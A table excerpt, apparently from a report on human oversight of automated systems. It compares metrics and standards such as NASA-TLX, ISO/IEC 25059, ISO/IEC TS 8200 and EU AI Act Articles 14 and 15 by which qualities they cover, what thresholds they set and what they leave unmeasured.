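| Common metrics (Steinfeld and colleagues) | Controllability, adaptability and task performance; the other four in part | Many measures; no thresholds | People's wishes, and a general count of dangerous actions |
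| Criteria for metrics (Donmez and colleagues) | None directly; they help in choosing measures for any of the seven | None | Which qualities matter for a given machine |
| NASA-TLX | Task performance, for cognitive costs only | Ratings up to 100; no threshold | Output, money and time |
| Trust questionnaires | None directly | Ratings; no threshold | Whether the machine deserves the trust |
| Analysis of interdependence (Johnson and colleagues) | Predictability and controllability | None | How much a better design would gain |
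| User roles for AI agents (Feng and colleagues) | Controllability in part | Five levels; no pass mark | How quickly and how well users can intervene |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Controllability and survivability; safety, effectiveness and adaptability in part | Definitions; no thresholds | People's forecasts |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | No general threshold | Whether the work is worth its cost |
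| AI Act, Article 14 | Controllability; safety and predictability in part | Two people for most remote identification; otherwise none | Time limits for intervening, and proof that overseers notice errors |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Survivability; safety and adaptability in part | Providers declare accuracy; no minimum | Which faults to test, and how much performance must remain |
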